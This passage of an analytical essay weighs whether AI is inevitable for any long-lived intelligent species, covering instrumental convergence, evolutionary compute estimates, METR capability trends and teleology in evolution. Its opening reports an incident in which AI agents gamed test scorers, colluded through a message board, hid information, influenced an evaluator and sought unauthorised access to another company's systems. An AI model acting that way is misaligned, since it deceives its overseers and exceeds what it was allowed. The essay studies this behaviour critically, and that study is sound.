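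The agents may instead have acquired a habit of gaming tests without reasoning about what would be useful, because training that rewards high scores strengthens whatever behaviour produced them. This would be closer to selection, which can also produce selfish-looking behaviour, than to the planning that Omohundro described. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by giving similar agents tasks on which gaming the scorer can't help. Agents that plan should mostly stop trying to game it, while agents with a habit might carry on.

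A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested a simpler explanation. Perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. This is more a good description of instrumental convergence than an alternative to it.

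The number of agents also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The agent in charge of the board gave the others jobs, so the 700 did not make 700 independent decisions. The 1,200 were at most a few per cent of all the agents, but we can't treat that as the rate at which agents choose to collude, because many of the others may never have found the board. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but we can't calculate a rate from those without knowing how many times the companies ran their agents.

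The incident therefore supports the modest claim that capable agents will sometimes seek unauthorised access and influence. It doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since the agents' aims seem to have been limited to the test. It also counts against relying on a model's good answers to moral questions, because the agents could presumably have explained why it is wrong to break into another company's systems.

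### Where the two claims differ

The table compares the inevitability claim with instrumental convergence.

| | Inevitability claim | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What an intelligent species builds over its history | Which intermediate goals an agent pursues |
| Condition | The species survives long enough | The agent has final goals and can plan for them |
| What would count against it | Long-lived species that could build AI and never do | Capable agents that ignore the listed goals even when these would help them |
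| Bearing on risk | Attempts to prevent AI for ever will fail, but the AI may be safe | AI may be dangerous, if anyone builds it |

Researchers can test instrumental convergence now by giving AI systems various goals and watching what they do. They can't test the inevitability claim in the same way, because we know of only one technological species and it is still developing AI.

Neither claim entails the other. If every long-lived species built AI that answered questions and delivered milk but did not seek power, the inevitability claim would be true, and instrumental convergence could still be false. Conversely, Omohundro could be right about how any chess robot would behave even if no species ever built one.

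The two claims also have different practical consequences. Someone who accepts only the inevitability claim has little reason to oppose AI as such, and might worry more about who will own it. Someone who accepts only instrumental convergence has a much stronger reason to try to stop people from building powerful AI agents, since the attempt might succeed and the danger might be great. Someone who accepts both would see a permanent ban as hopeless, and could more sensibly try to delay AI until people know how to give it acceptable goals.

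Instrumental convergence is relevant to the replacement step, because an AI that tends to seek resources its makers need is more likely to displace them. Like Good's argument, instrumental convergence applies only after somebody has built the machine.

### Treating a civilisation as an agent

One argument connects the two claims by treating a civilisation as an agent with goals. More intelligence would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would seek more intelligence, and it would build AI as the most effective way to get it. If the argument worked, it would give Dick's Intelligence Principle the justification it lacks, and it would apply even to a civilisation without rivals.

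Gallow's distinction is already a problem here, because intelligence could be useful to a civilisation without being worth the resources it takes. Bostrom himself wrote that an agent might prefer less intelligence if it can rely on expert advice or if thinking uses a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. A comfortable civilisation that expects few new problems might not want more intelligence either.

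Bostrom also lists reasons why a single power that controlled a whole world might decline to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, its values might forbid it, or it might fear helping rebels or threatening its own stability. Any of these reasons could apply to AI, and a power without rivals would not have to worry about losing an arms race.

A more basic problem is that most societies have no single, stable goal. Suppose a society consists of three equally large groups that must choose between unrestricted AI, restricted AI and a ban. The enthusiasts prefer unrestricted AI, then restricted AI, then a ban. The cautious prefer restricted AI, then a ban, then unrestricted AI. The libertarians' first choice is a ban, but they would rather have unrestricted AI than let the government decide who may use it. Different majorities then prefer unrestricted AI to restricted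 AI, restricted AI to a ban, and a ban to unrestricted AI. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the society's majority preferences form a cycle.

Omohundro used a circle like this to explain why agents should become more rational. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving between them. Other agents can also exploit that person, so competition tends to remove the inconsistency. But a civilisation alone on its planet has no competitor to exploit it. Omohundro also noted that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, and a society has many more such parts than a chess robot.

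Companies and governments are more like agents than whole civilisations are, and competition between them may well lead somebody to build AI. But that competition is Dafoe's mechanism, which doesn't require the civilisation itself to have goals.

If a civilisation did have a single, stable goal, it would still have a reason to be careful about AI, because Bostrom's list includes goal-content integrity as well as cognitive enhancement. A more intelligent successor with different aims would be very good at achieving things its makers don't want. Suppose the civilisation expects to achieve 60% of what it values without AI, 100% with an AI that shares its aims, and nothing with an AI that doesn't. It should then build AI only if the chance of shared aims is above 60%. If research could raise that chance, the civilisation might do better to wait. The numbers are invented, but they show that instrumental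 convergence can favour either building AI or refusing to build it, depending on how well the makers can control what they build.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) challenges the idea that rational agents must preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. If this is right, a civilisation could let its aims change without being irrational. But the argument applies less well to people who keep their aims and build a machine that will work against those aims, because they still have a reason not to build it.

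AI systems would face the same problem. An AI pursuing goals would have a reason not to build a more intelligent AI until it could pass those goals on. Good's intelligence explosion might therefore pause at the first machine able to recognize this danger, unless its makers or rivals forced it to continue. The agent that handed over the message board faced less of this risk because its successor was working on the same test.

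The attempted derivation therefore works better for the assistance version than for the replacement version. A united civilisation would have good reason to build AI that it was confident of keeping on its side, and good reason not to build AI that would take over and pursue other aims. If such a replacement happens, it will more likely be because the makers made a mistake, were competing with each other, or didn't mind what came after them.

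## How the claim compares with trends in AI capability

AI can replace a species only if someone can build it, so the inevitability claim also depends on human-level AI being feasible. One argument people give for feasibility is that evolution produced human intelligence through an undirected process. Another extrapolates from the fairly steady rate at which AI systems have been improving. Both arguments concern what people on Earth can do, and mostly what they can do soon, whereas the inevitability claim covers every intelligent species that lasts long enough.

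### Evolution as proof that it can be done

Moravec made an evolutionary argument long before he wrote *Mind Children*, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), which compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly before anyone built an aeroplane, and octopuses, crows and people show that matter can think. He concluded that, in general, if we find something in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. That is true only if something can be extremely difficult to design without being "impossibly" difficult. Biologists still can't build a living cell from simple chemicals, though bacteria appeared more than three billion years ago.

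Moravec thought AI researchers were failing because they lacked computing power. By his estimate, the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a gap of about that size in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that the ideas of the day might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. Both had a point, since human-level AI didn't arrive in the 1980s and later advances have taken new methods as well as vastly more computing power.

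In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued more formally that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, we can too, probably within centuries. Engineers should get there faster because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. But his conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of desire to build AI, and active efforts to prevent it. Disagreements over the building step are about these same defeaters. Even if Chalmers is right that we can build AI, it remains open whether we or anyone else will.

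He also distrusted forecasts based on faster hardware, because he thought software was the bottleneck. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

### The planets where evolution failed

Human-level intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare a universe where it evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. Observers in either universe would find that they had evolved, so because of this observation selection effect, we may not be able to infer from our own evolution which of the two we live in. If we live in the second, the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence gives us no reason to expect that engineers can.

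How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

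The self-indication assumption fully rescues the evolutionary argument, since a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. But I wouldn't rely much on the assumption, because it favors easy evolution almost regardless of the evidence. If biologists found evidence that made it a trillion trillion times as probable that intelligence is hard to evolve as that it is easy, someone who accepted the assumption would still be confident that it is easy. They would also have to be certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if they initially gave that any chance at all.

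Without that assumption, the evidence has to come from things our existence didn't require. Shulman and Bostrom use the octopuses, crows and elephants, which suggest that evolving a crow's mind from a primitive nervous system isn't extraordinarily hard. For the rest of the way to human intelligence, they use Carter's model of hard steps, and infer that probably at most one such step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This helps, but all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the part that took luck. A crow's brain may also work in a way that evolution couldn't easily extend to human level, much as making a chess program better at chess doesn't make it a general thinker.

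The implications for AI depend on which step toward intelligence was lucky. If it was the origin of life or of cells with a nucleus, engineers can ignore it, because computers don't need cells. Intelligence could then be extremely rare in the universe, and AI could still be easy for any intelligent species that did evolve. If the lucky step was the evolution of the brain's design, AI might be hard as well. An empty galaxy is therefore only weak evidence that AI is impossible.

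### The cost of rerunning evolution

One way to create AI could be to simulate the evolution of intelligence on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate 10^25 neurons, roughly the number in all the animals alive at once, through a billion years of evolution in one year. They got between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 operations per second. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century of growth would not have been enough.

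Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in her 2020 forecast, often called Bio Anchors. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, summarises it, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and compared the computing needed to train AI with several biological quantities. One was all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her derivation. Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor, with about 10^21 alive at any time and each brain performing 10,000 operations a second:

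10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure of 10^41 is 200 trillion times larger. If the Grok 4 run cost half a billion dollars, 10^41 operations at the same price would cost nearly a billion years of the world's present economic output. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years at that rate, but the price of computing would have to fall drastically for anyone to afford a run that large.

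Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI labels many of its training estimates speculative, and companies may have done larger training runs without publishing the details. Sempere objects to the evolutionary figure because neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation needs a world as well as brains. Nobody knows how detailed that world must be. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates from 10^45 operations, based on thermodynamics, to 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. It also lists an allowance for luck of up to a factor of a million. If only one living planet in a million produces intelligence, we should expect to simulate about a million of them before it appears.

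Other corrections lower the estimate of how much computation is needed. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of evolution produced other things, such as immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude by selecting for intelligence alone, but they couldn't say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

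The gap shows that brute-force evolution won't produce AI soon. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will arrive, because no leading company is using that method. Natural selection works on random changes, with little more feedback from each animal than how many offspring it left. When engineers train a neural network, they calculate how to adjust every connection to reduce its errors. They also train it on text that people have already written, so it builds on the results of biological and cultural evolution without having to repeat them. Cotra gave the evolutionary figure only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

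Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks late to many people, for a reason unrelated to worms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with what happened. She expected effective computing (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growth by a factor of a trillion takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Most of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she expected. She had taken that estimate mainly from one paper on image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

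In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the model's median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then corrected a few growth rates in Davidson's version to match the measured ones, which moved the date another 13 years earlier, to 2030. We don't yet know which date is closest to correct.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes closer than Cotra's forecast to the inevitability claim, because he applies it to evolution in general. He argues that each stage of biological or technological evolution produces better means of making the next, so progress speeds up. He also expects the rate of exponential growth to increase. In 2001 he predicted that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

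Ray Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) of milestones such as the first cells, the first tools and the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the gaps between events appear to shrink towards zero.

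The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied that 15 lists from different sources gave much the same line. But people who draw up such lists all tend to notice recent events. They may count the telephone and the computer separately but put a hundred million years of animal evolution under one heading.

The scales make this worse. An event that happened 50 years ago can't be followed by a gap of more than 50 years, so recent events are bound to have short gaps. A family history shows the effect. Your grandfather was born 100 years ago, you were born 30 years ago, you moved house three years ago, your last birthday was six months ago, and you had breakfast this morning. The gaps are 70 years, 27 years, two and a half years and half a year. On Kurzweil's axes they also make a nearly straight line, so events seem to accelerate towards this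 morning.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had collected many of the milestones Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential curve and an S-shaped one, which rises quickly and then levels off. He preferred the S-shaped curve and inferred that the rate of change had already peaked. The two curves look almost the same until growth starts to slow, so we can't tell from the early part of a trend which one we are on. But Modis's forecast relies on the same milestones, so it is open to the same complaint about how people choose them.

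### How long a task AI can finish

Most forecasters now use measurements of AI systems instead of milestones. The best known come from METR, which evaluates AI systems. It gives them tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about four minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its older set of tasks. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The trend since 2019 was slower, with a doubling time of about seven months.

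By spring 2026, some AI systems were too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

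The update included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the systems were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is harder to train one this way to choose a good research question.

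The projected date for AI systems to handle month-long software tasks depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a full-time working month, about 167 hours, requires 3.4 doublings. That would take 13 to 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from spring 2026, AI systems would complete such tasks half the time by about the middle of 2027 in the first case and by spring 2028 in the second. They would still fail the other half, so someone would have to check which attempts succeeded.

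The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The starting point could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. With a four-month doubling time, AI would then reach a time horizon of one working month in 9 to 18 months.

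Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024. It gives less reason to expect a slowdown now, because Fithian found a more regular relationship between human time and difficulty for longer tasks.

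### An index, a set of games and an internal report

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024, so progress in released models has been fast but has not accelerated much.

Unreleased models may show a different trend. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that the company's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic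 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This looks like a mild form of the feedback that Good described, though people still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant.

There are several reasons to be careful with that finding. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Even *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that presents the report as alarming, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

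ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best AI score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score using the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so a score can depend heavily on the software used to run the model. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the test will not show the next few years of progress.

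### Reasons to expect slower progress

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like these exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than forecast. Naam attributes the gap to test designers choosing tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy.

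This is probably the best evidence on the sceptical side, because it comes from real work and agrees with METR's own results on judgement. But five months is a short period, and Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Staff may also give the systems harder jobs as they improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

Progress may also slow because companies can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. Much of the recent improvement came from this method, in which a system practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. When reinforcement learning took up 1% of the computing for a model, a company could increase it 99-fold while only doubling the total. Once it takes up half, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026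 or 2027 for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in computing for modest gains, also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more initial training than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

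Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn how the physical world behaves well enough to predict and plan. If he is right, the current trend will level off short of human ability. His objection is only to language models, and he is trying to build human-level AI with systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

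*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and that of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, was 2047. These dates are late partly because the definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A system that could do a month of programming might still fall well short of that. The institute has also found that its median expert tends to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

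### Money, chips and other civilisations

Trends in AI capability partly reflect how much people have decided to spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. At that growth rate, their spending would exceed the world's present annual output in about nine years, so the growth has to slow down. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Each doubling required investors to provide money, suppliers to deliver chips, and somebody to find the electricity. Any of them, or a government, could refuse, and companies have already paused training for safety reasons.

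Progress wouldn't necessarily stop if computing stopped growing. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* divides the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective computing into a 3.6-fold increase in computing itself and a 3-fold improvement in algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a year's progress would take a little over two years. It would probably take longer, since researchers use a great deal of computing to find better algorithms.

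The trends are good evidence that people can build AI that does long, checkable intellectual tasks, and that they could soon extend this to tasks that take a person weeks. They are now better evidence of feasibility than Moravec's crows and octopuses, because a working machine is better evidence of what machines can do than an animal is. If silicon chips can do such work here, they could also do it on other planets, where the same physics applies.

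The pace of AI progress does not generalize to other intelligent species in the same way, because it depends on our investors, our chip factories and the enormous amount of text that people had already put online. It also has little bearing on whether AI is inevitable, since the inevitability claim doesn't specify a date. Someone can accept that claim and not expect human-level AI until 2150, or expect it in 2028 and still think it was not inevitable.

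To see how much trends in AI capability should change our estimate, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that no civilisation can build human-level AI. If it can be built, they think a typical long-lived civilisation has a 20% chance of never choosing to build it. They should then put the probability that such a civilisation builds it at 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. Proof that it can be built would raise this to 80%. Going higher would require evidence about what other civilisations choose, which measurements of our own machines can't provide.

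## Whether the claim reads a purpose into evolution

People who think AI is inevitable everywhere, not just on Earth, often appeal to the direction of evolution. Critics reply that evolution has no direction of the kind this argument requires, and that people who make the argument have read a purpose into evolution without noticing.

### Goals, drives and spreading

A process can move in one direction for different reasons. A woman driving to the coast has a goal, so if the police close her road, she looks for another. A river has a built-in drive but no goal. Gravity pulls it downhill at every point, whether or not that leads to the ocean. The Jordan, for example, ends in the Dead Sea. Ink released beside the glass wall of a water tank has neither a goal nor a drive. Each molecule is as likely to move left as right, yet the ink's average distance from the wall grows because it can't spread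 through the glass.

If evolution had intelligence as a goal, intelligence would evolve by another route whenever one lineage failed to develop it. If evolution had only a drive toward intelligence, intelligence would tend to rise in most lineages until something stopped it. If intelligence merely spreads out from a minimum level, the cleverest animals will get cleverer while most organisms stay much as they were.

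A claim about evolution is teleological only if it involves a goal. A drive needs a mechanism, such as natural selection for better problem-solving, and such a mechanism can exist without anybody having intended the result.

### A random walk beside a wall

Mussini's account of how animals became intelligent starts from a random walk. Gould had used the same idea in *Full House* (1996) to explain how life could become more complex without being driven to. He imagined a drunk staggering at random along a pavement, with the wall of a bar on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunk always ends up in the gutter, because the wall blocks him on the other side. For life, the wall stands for the least complexity an organism can have and survive. Life probably began close to that minimum, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

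Suppose 16 lineages start at the minimum level of complexity. In each step, half of the lineages at every level gain one unit of complexity and the other half lose one, except at the minimum, where the other half stay because they can't get any simpler.

| Units above the minimum | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
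| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.19 |

The maximum and the average both rise, although no lineage tends to become more complex. The minimum is still the most common level after four steps, much as bacteria are still the most common organisms. The rise also slows. The lineages would average about 7.5 units above the minimum after 100 steps and only about 15.5 after 400.

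*Evolutionary Trends* shows the same thing happening with body size when a group of species starts near its smallest possible size. Without that lower limit, the average size would stay the same, but the maximum would usually still rise as the group diversified. We should therefore expect the brainiest animals to have become brainier, as Drake observed, with or without a drive.

The random walk also lends the inevitability claim some support. If a lineage's walk never ended, it would eventually reach any level of complexity, even with no drive toward it. But it would take 10,100 steps on average to reach level 100, and the lineage would then be as likely to lose complexity as to gain more. Most real lineages die out long before taking that many steps. If intelligence arises this way, the claim depends almost entirely on the condition that a lineage "survives long enough", and very little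 on evolution's tendencies.

### How to tell a drive from a spread

Gould showed that a trend can occur without a drive, but not that the actual trend had none. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea worked out ways to check whether it did. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (1996), he calls a trend driven if increases outnumber decreases within lineages, and passive if it comes from lineages spreading away from a boundary.

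One of his tests is whether the simplest members of a group become more complex as the group diversifies. If they do, the trend is probably driven. If they don't, it may or may not be driven, because a few species can stay simple when the drive is weak. So the survival of bacteria, which people often cite as evidence against progress in evolution, doesn't show whether the trend is driven.

The other test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how many lineages gained complexity and how many lost it. It has to leave out lineages near the minimum, because they have little or no complexity to lose. In the last step of the table, five of the ten lineages that started above the minimum gained complexity and five lost it. Including the three that started at the minimum, all of which gained, would make the count eight gains to five losses and wrongly suggest a drive toward complexity.

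McShea also chose to define complexity as the number of different parts or interactions in an organism, or the number of levels at which parts are nested inside wholes, whether or not they do anything useful. By this standard, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Leaving usefulness out of the definition lets us ask whether complex organisms are more intelligent or more successful without assuming the answer.

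McShea's results were mixed. In free-living aquatic arthropods, the number of leg types rose during the first half of their history and then levelled off. The minimum also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. Backbones became more varied between fish and mammals, but comparisons of ancestors with descendants showed no bias, so that trend looks passive. Living in colonies became more common among sponges and less common among corals. The highest number of cell types in any animal has risen, but biologists have studied vertebrate cells far more closely than others, so they have probably found more types in them. McShea concluded that the evidence supported only "an emphatic agnosticism".

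Later work has found at least one good case of a driven trend. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, compared 12 pairs of ancient and related living crustaceans and found that the limbs had become more specialised in at least 10 of them. A trend can also be partly driven and partly passive. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, developed a method for separating the two parts and applied it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, a group of shellfish.

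McShea later argued for a drive that doesn't need natural selection. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that parts which start out alike tend to become different as each accumulates its own accidents, just as the pickets of a new fence come to look different as they weather. If they are right, complexity in McShea's sense has a built-in tendency to increase. But this is a tendency towards variety, and greater variety doesn't by itself make anything work better.

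None of these studies measured intelligence, so they can't show whether evolution drives it. They do show that a drive in one group or trait is weak evidence for a drive in others. McShea also found no reliable evidence that humans are especially complex overall. He expects the human brain to be extraordinarily complex, but he expects the same of any highly specialised organ, such as the branching tentacles of certain marine worms. He suspected that biologists were using "complexity" as a respectable word for progress, by which they meant closeness to humans.

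### Progress as a faith

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin openly took the opposite view. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter has an inner, mental side that grows as matter becomes more complex. He thought evolution had a main axis, which ran through nervous systems to humanity. He also thought human minds were forming a layer of thought around the Earth and would one day converge on what he called the Omega Point, where they would meet God.

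The biologist Peter Medawar reviewed Teilhard's book in the journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He complained that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" for things nobody could measure, and then reasoned as if the words still had their scientific meaning. He also saw no evidence that evolution had a main axis. A biologist can trace a line from early fish to flounders as easily as to people.

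In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the philosopher Mary Midgley called this way of thinking the escalator fallacy, the idea that evolution carries life steadily upwards through humanity to something higher. She traced it to Lamarck and Herbert Spencer, and contrasted it with Darwin's picture of a branching bush on which no twig is the top. One of her examples was the scientist William Day, who expected a new species called "Omega man" to arise from humanity, perhaps with mechanical help.

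Darwin did not completely avoid describing evolution as an ascent. In a passage of the *Origin* that McShea quotes, he wrote that later species had beaten earlier ones in the race for life and were to that extent "higher in the scale of nature". He meant this in a fairly modest sense, since a species can outcompete its predecessors without evolving towards a goal.

Midgley thought everyone needed a grand picture of where they came from, but she objected to scientists presenting hopes about the future as results of biology. That objection is fair, though showing that a belief works like a religion doesn't show that it is false. Somebody could believe for entirely religious reasons that AI is the next stage of evolution and still be right about what happens.

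### Rewording the claim

A better way to find a hidden purpose is to remove the purposive words and see whether the argument still works. Biologists who say that genes are selfish or that a flower "wants" to attract bees can always restate this in terms of which variants left more copies. If the argument about AI can't be restated in the same way, it depends on evolution having a purpose.

Dick's Intelligence Principle partly avoids reading a purpose into evolution. He calls the improvement of intelligence a "driving force", which we could reword as the claim that societies which improve intelligence tend to outlast those that don't. That claim might be false, but it doesn't involve a purpose. His reply to moral objections, that they may fade as the principle "asserts itself", doesn't make sense under this rewording, because a tendency can't act against people who reject it. The objections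 would fade only if the people who hold them changed their minds or lost to competitors, and Dick would have to say which he expects and why.

Moravec's argument about competition between biological and artificial life can also be stated without giving evolution a purpose, but his comparison of machines to children is harder to reword. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec calls future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". Parents usually want their children to inherit, and children usually look after their parents or at least don't kill them. Calling machines our children makes replacement sound like an inheritance, but it gives no reason to expect that we would want machines to inherit or that they would look after us or even let us live.

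Kurzweil reads the most purpose into evolution. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he lists knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love as things that evolution increases, notes that religions describe God as having all of them without limit, and concludes that evolution "moves inexorably toward this conception of God". This is close to Teilhard's Omega Point, and Medawar's objection applies to it. The process that produced us also left tapeworms without guts and cave fish without sight. Kurzweil's argument that competition keeps companies improving computers doesn't depend on this passage.

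More recent wording often comes from software. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could either merge with machines or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Elon Musk used the same word in October 2026. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes his post calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Programmers write a bootloader to get the main system running, and "success condition" also implies that somebody set a task, but nobody designed humanity to start anything. Without the metaphor, Musk is saying only that he would be pleased if superintelligence spread.

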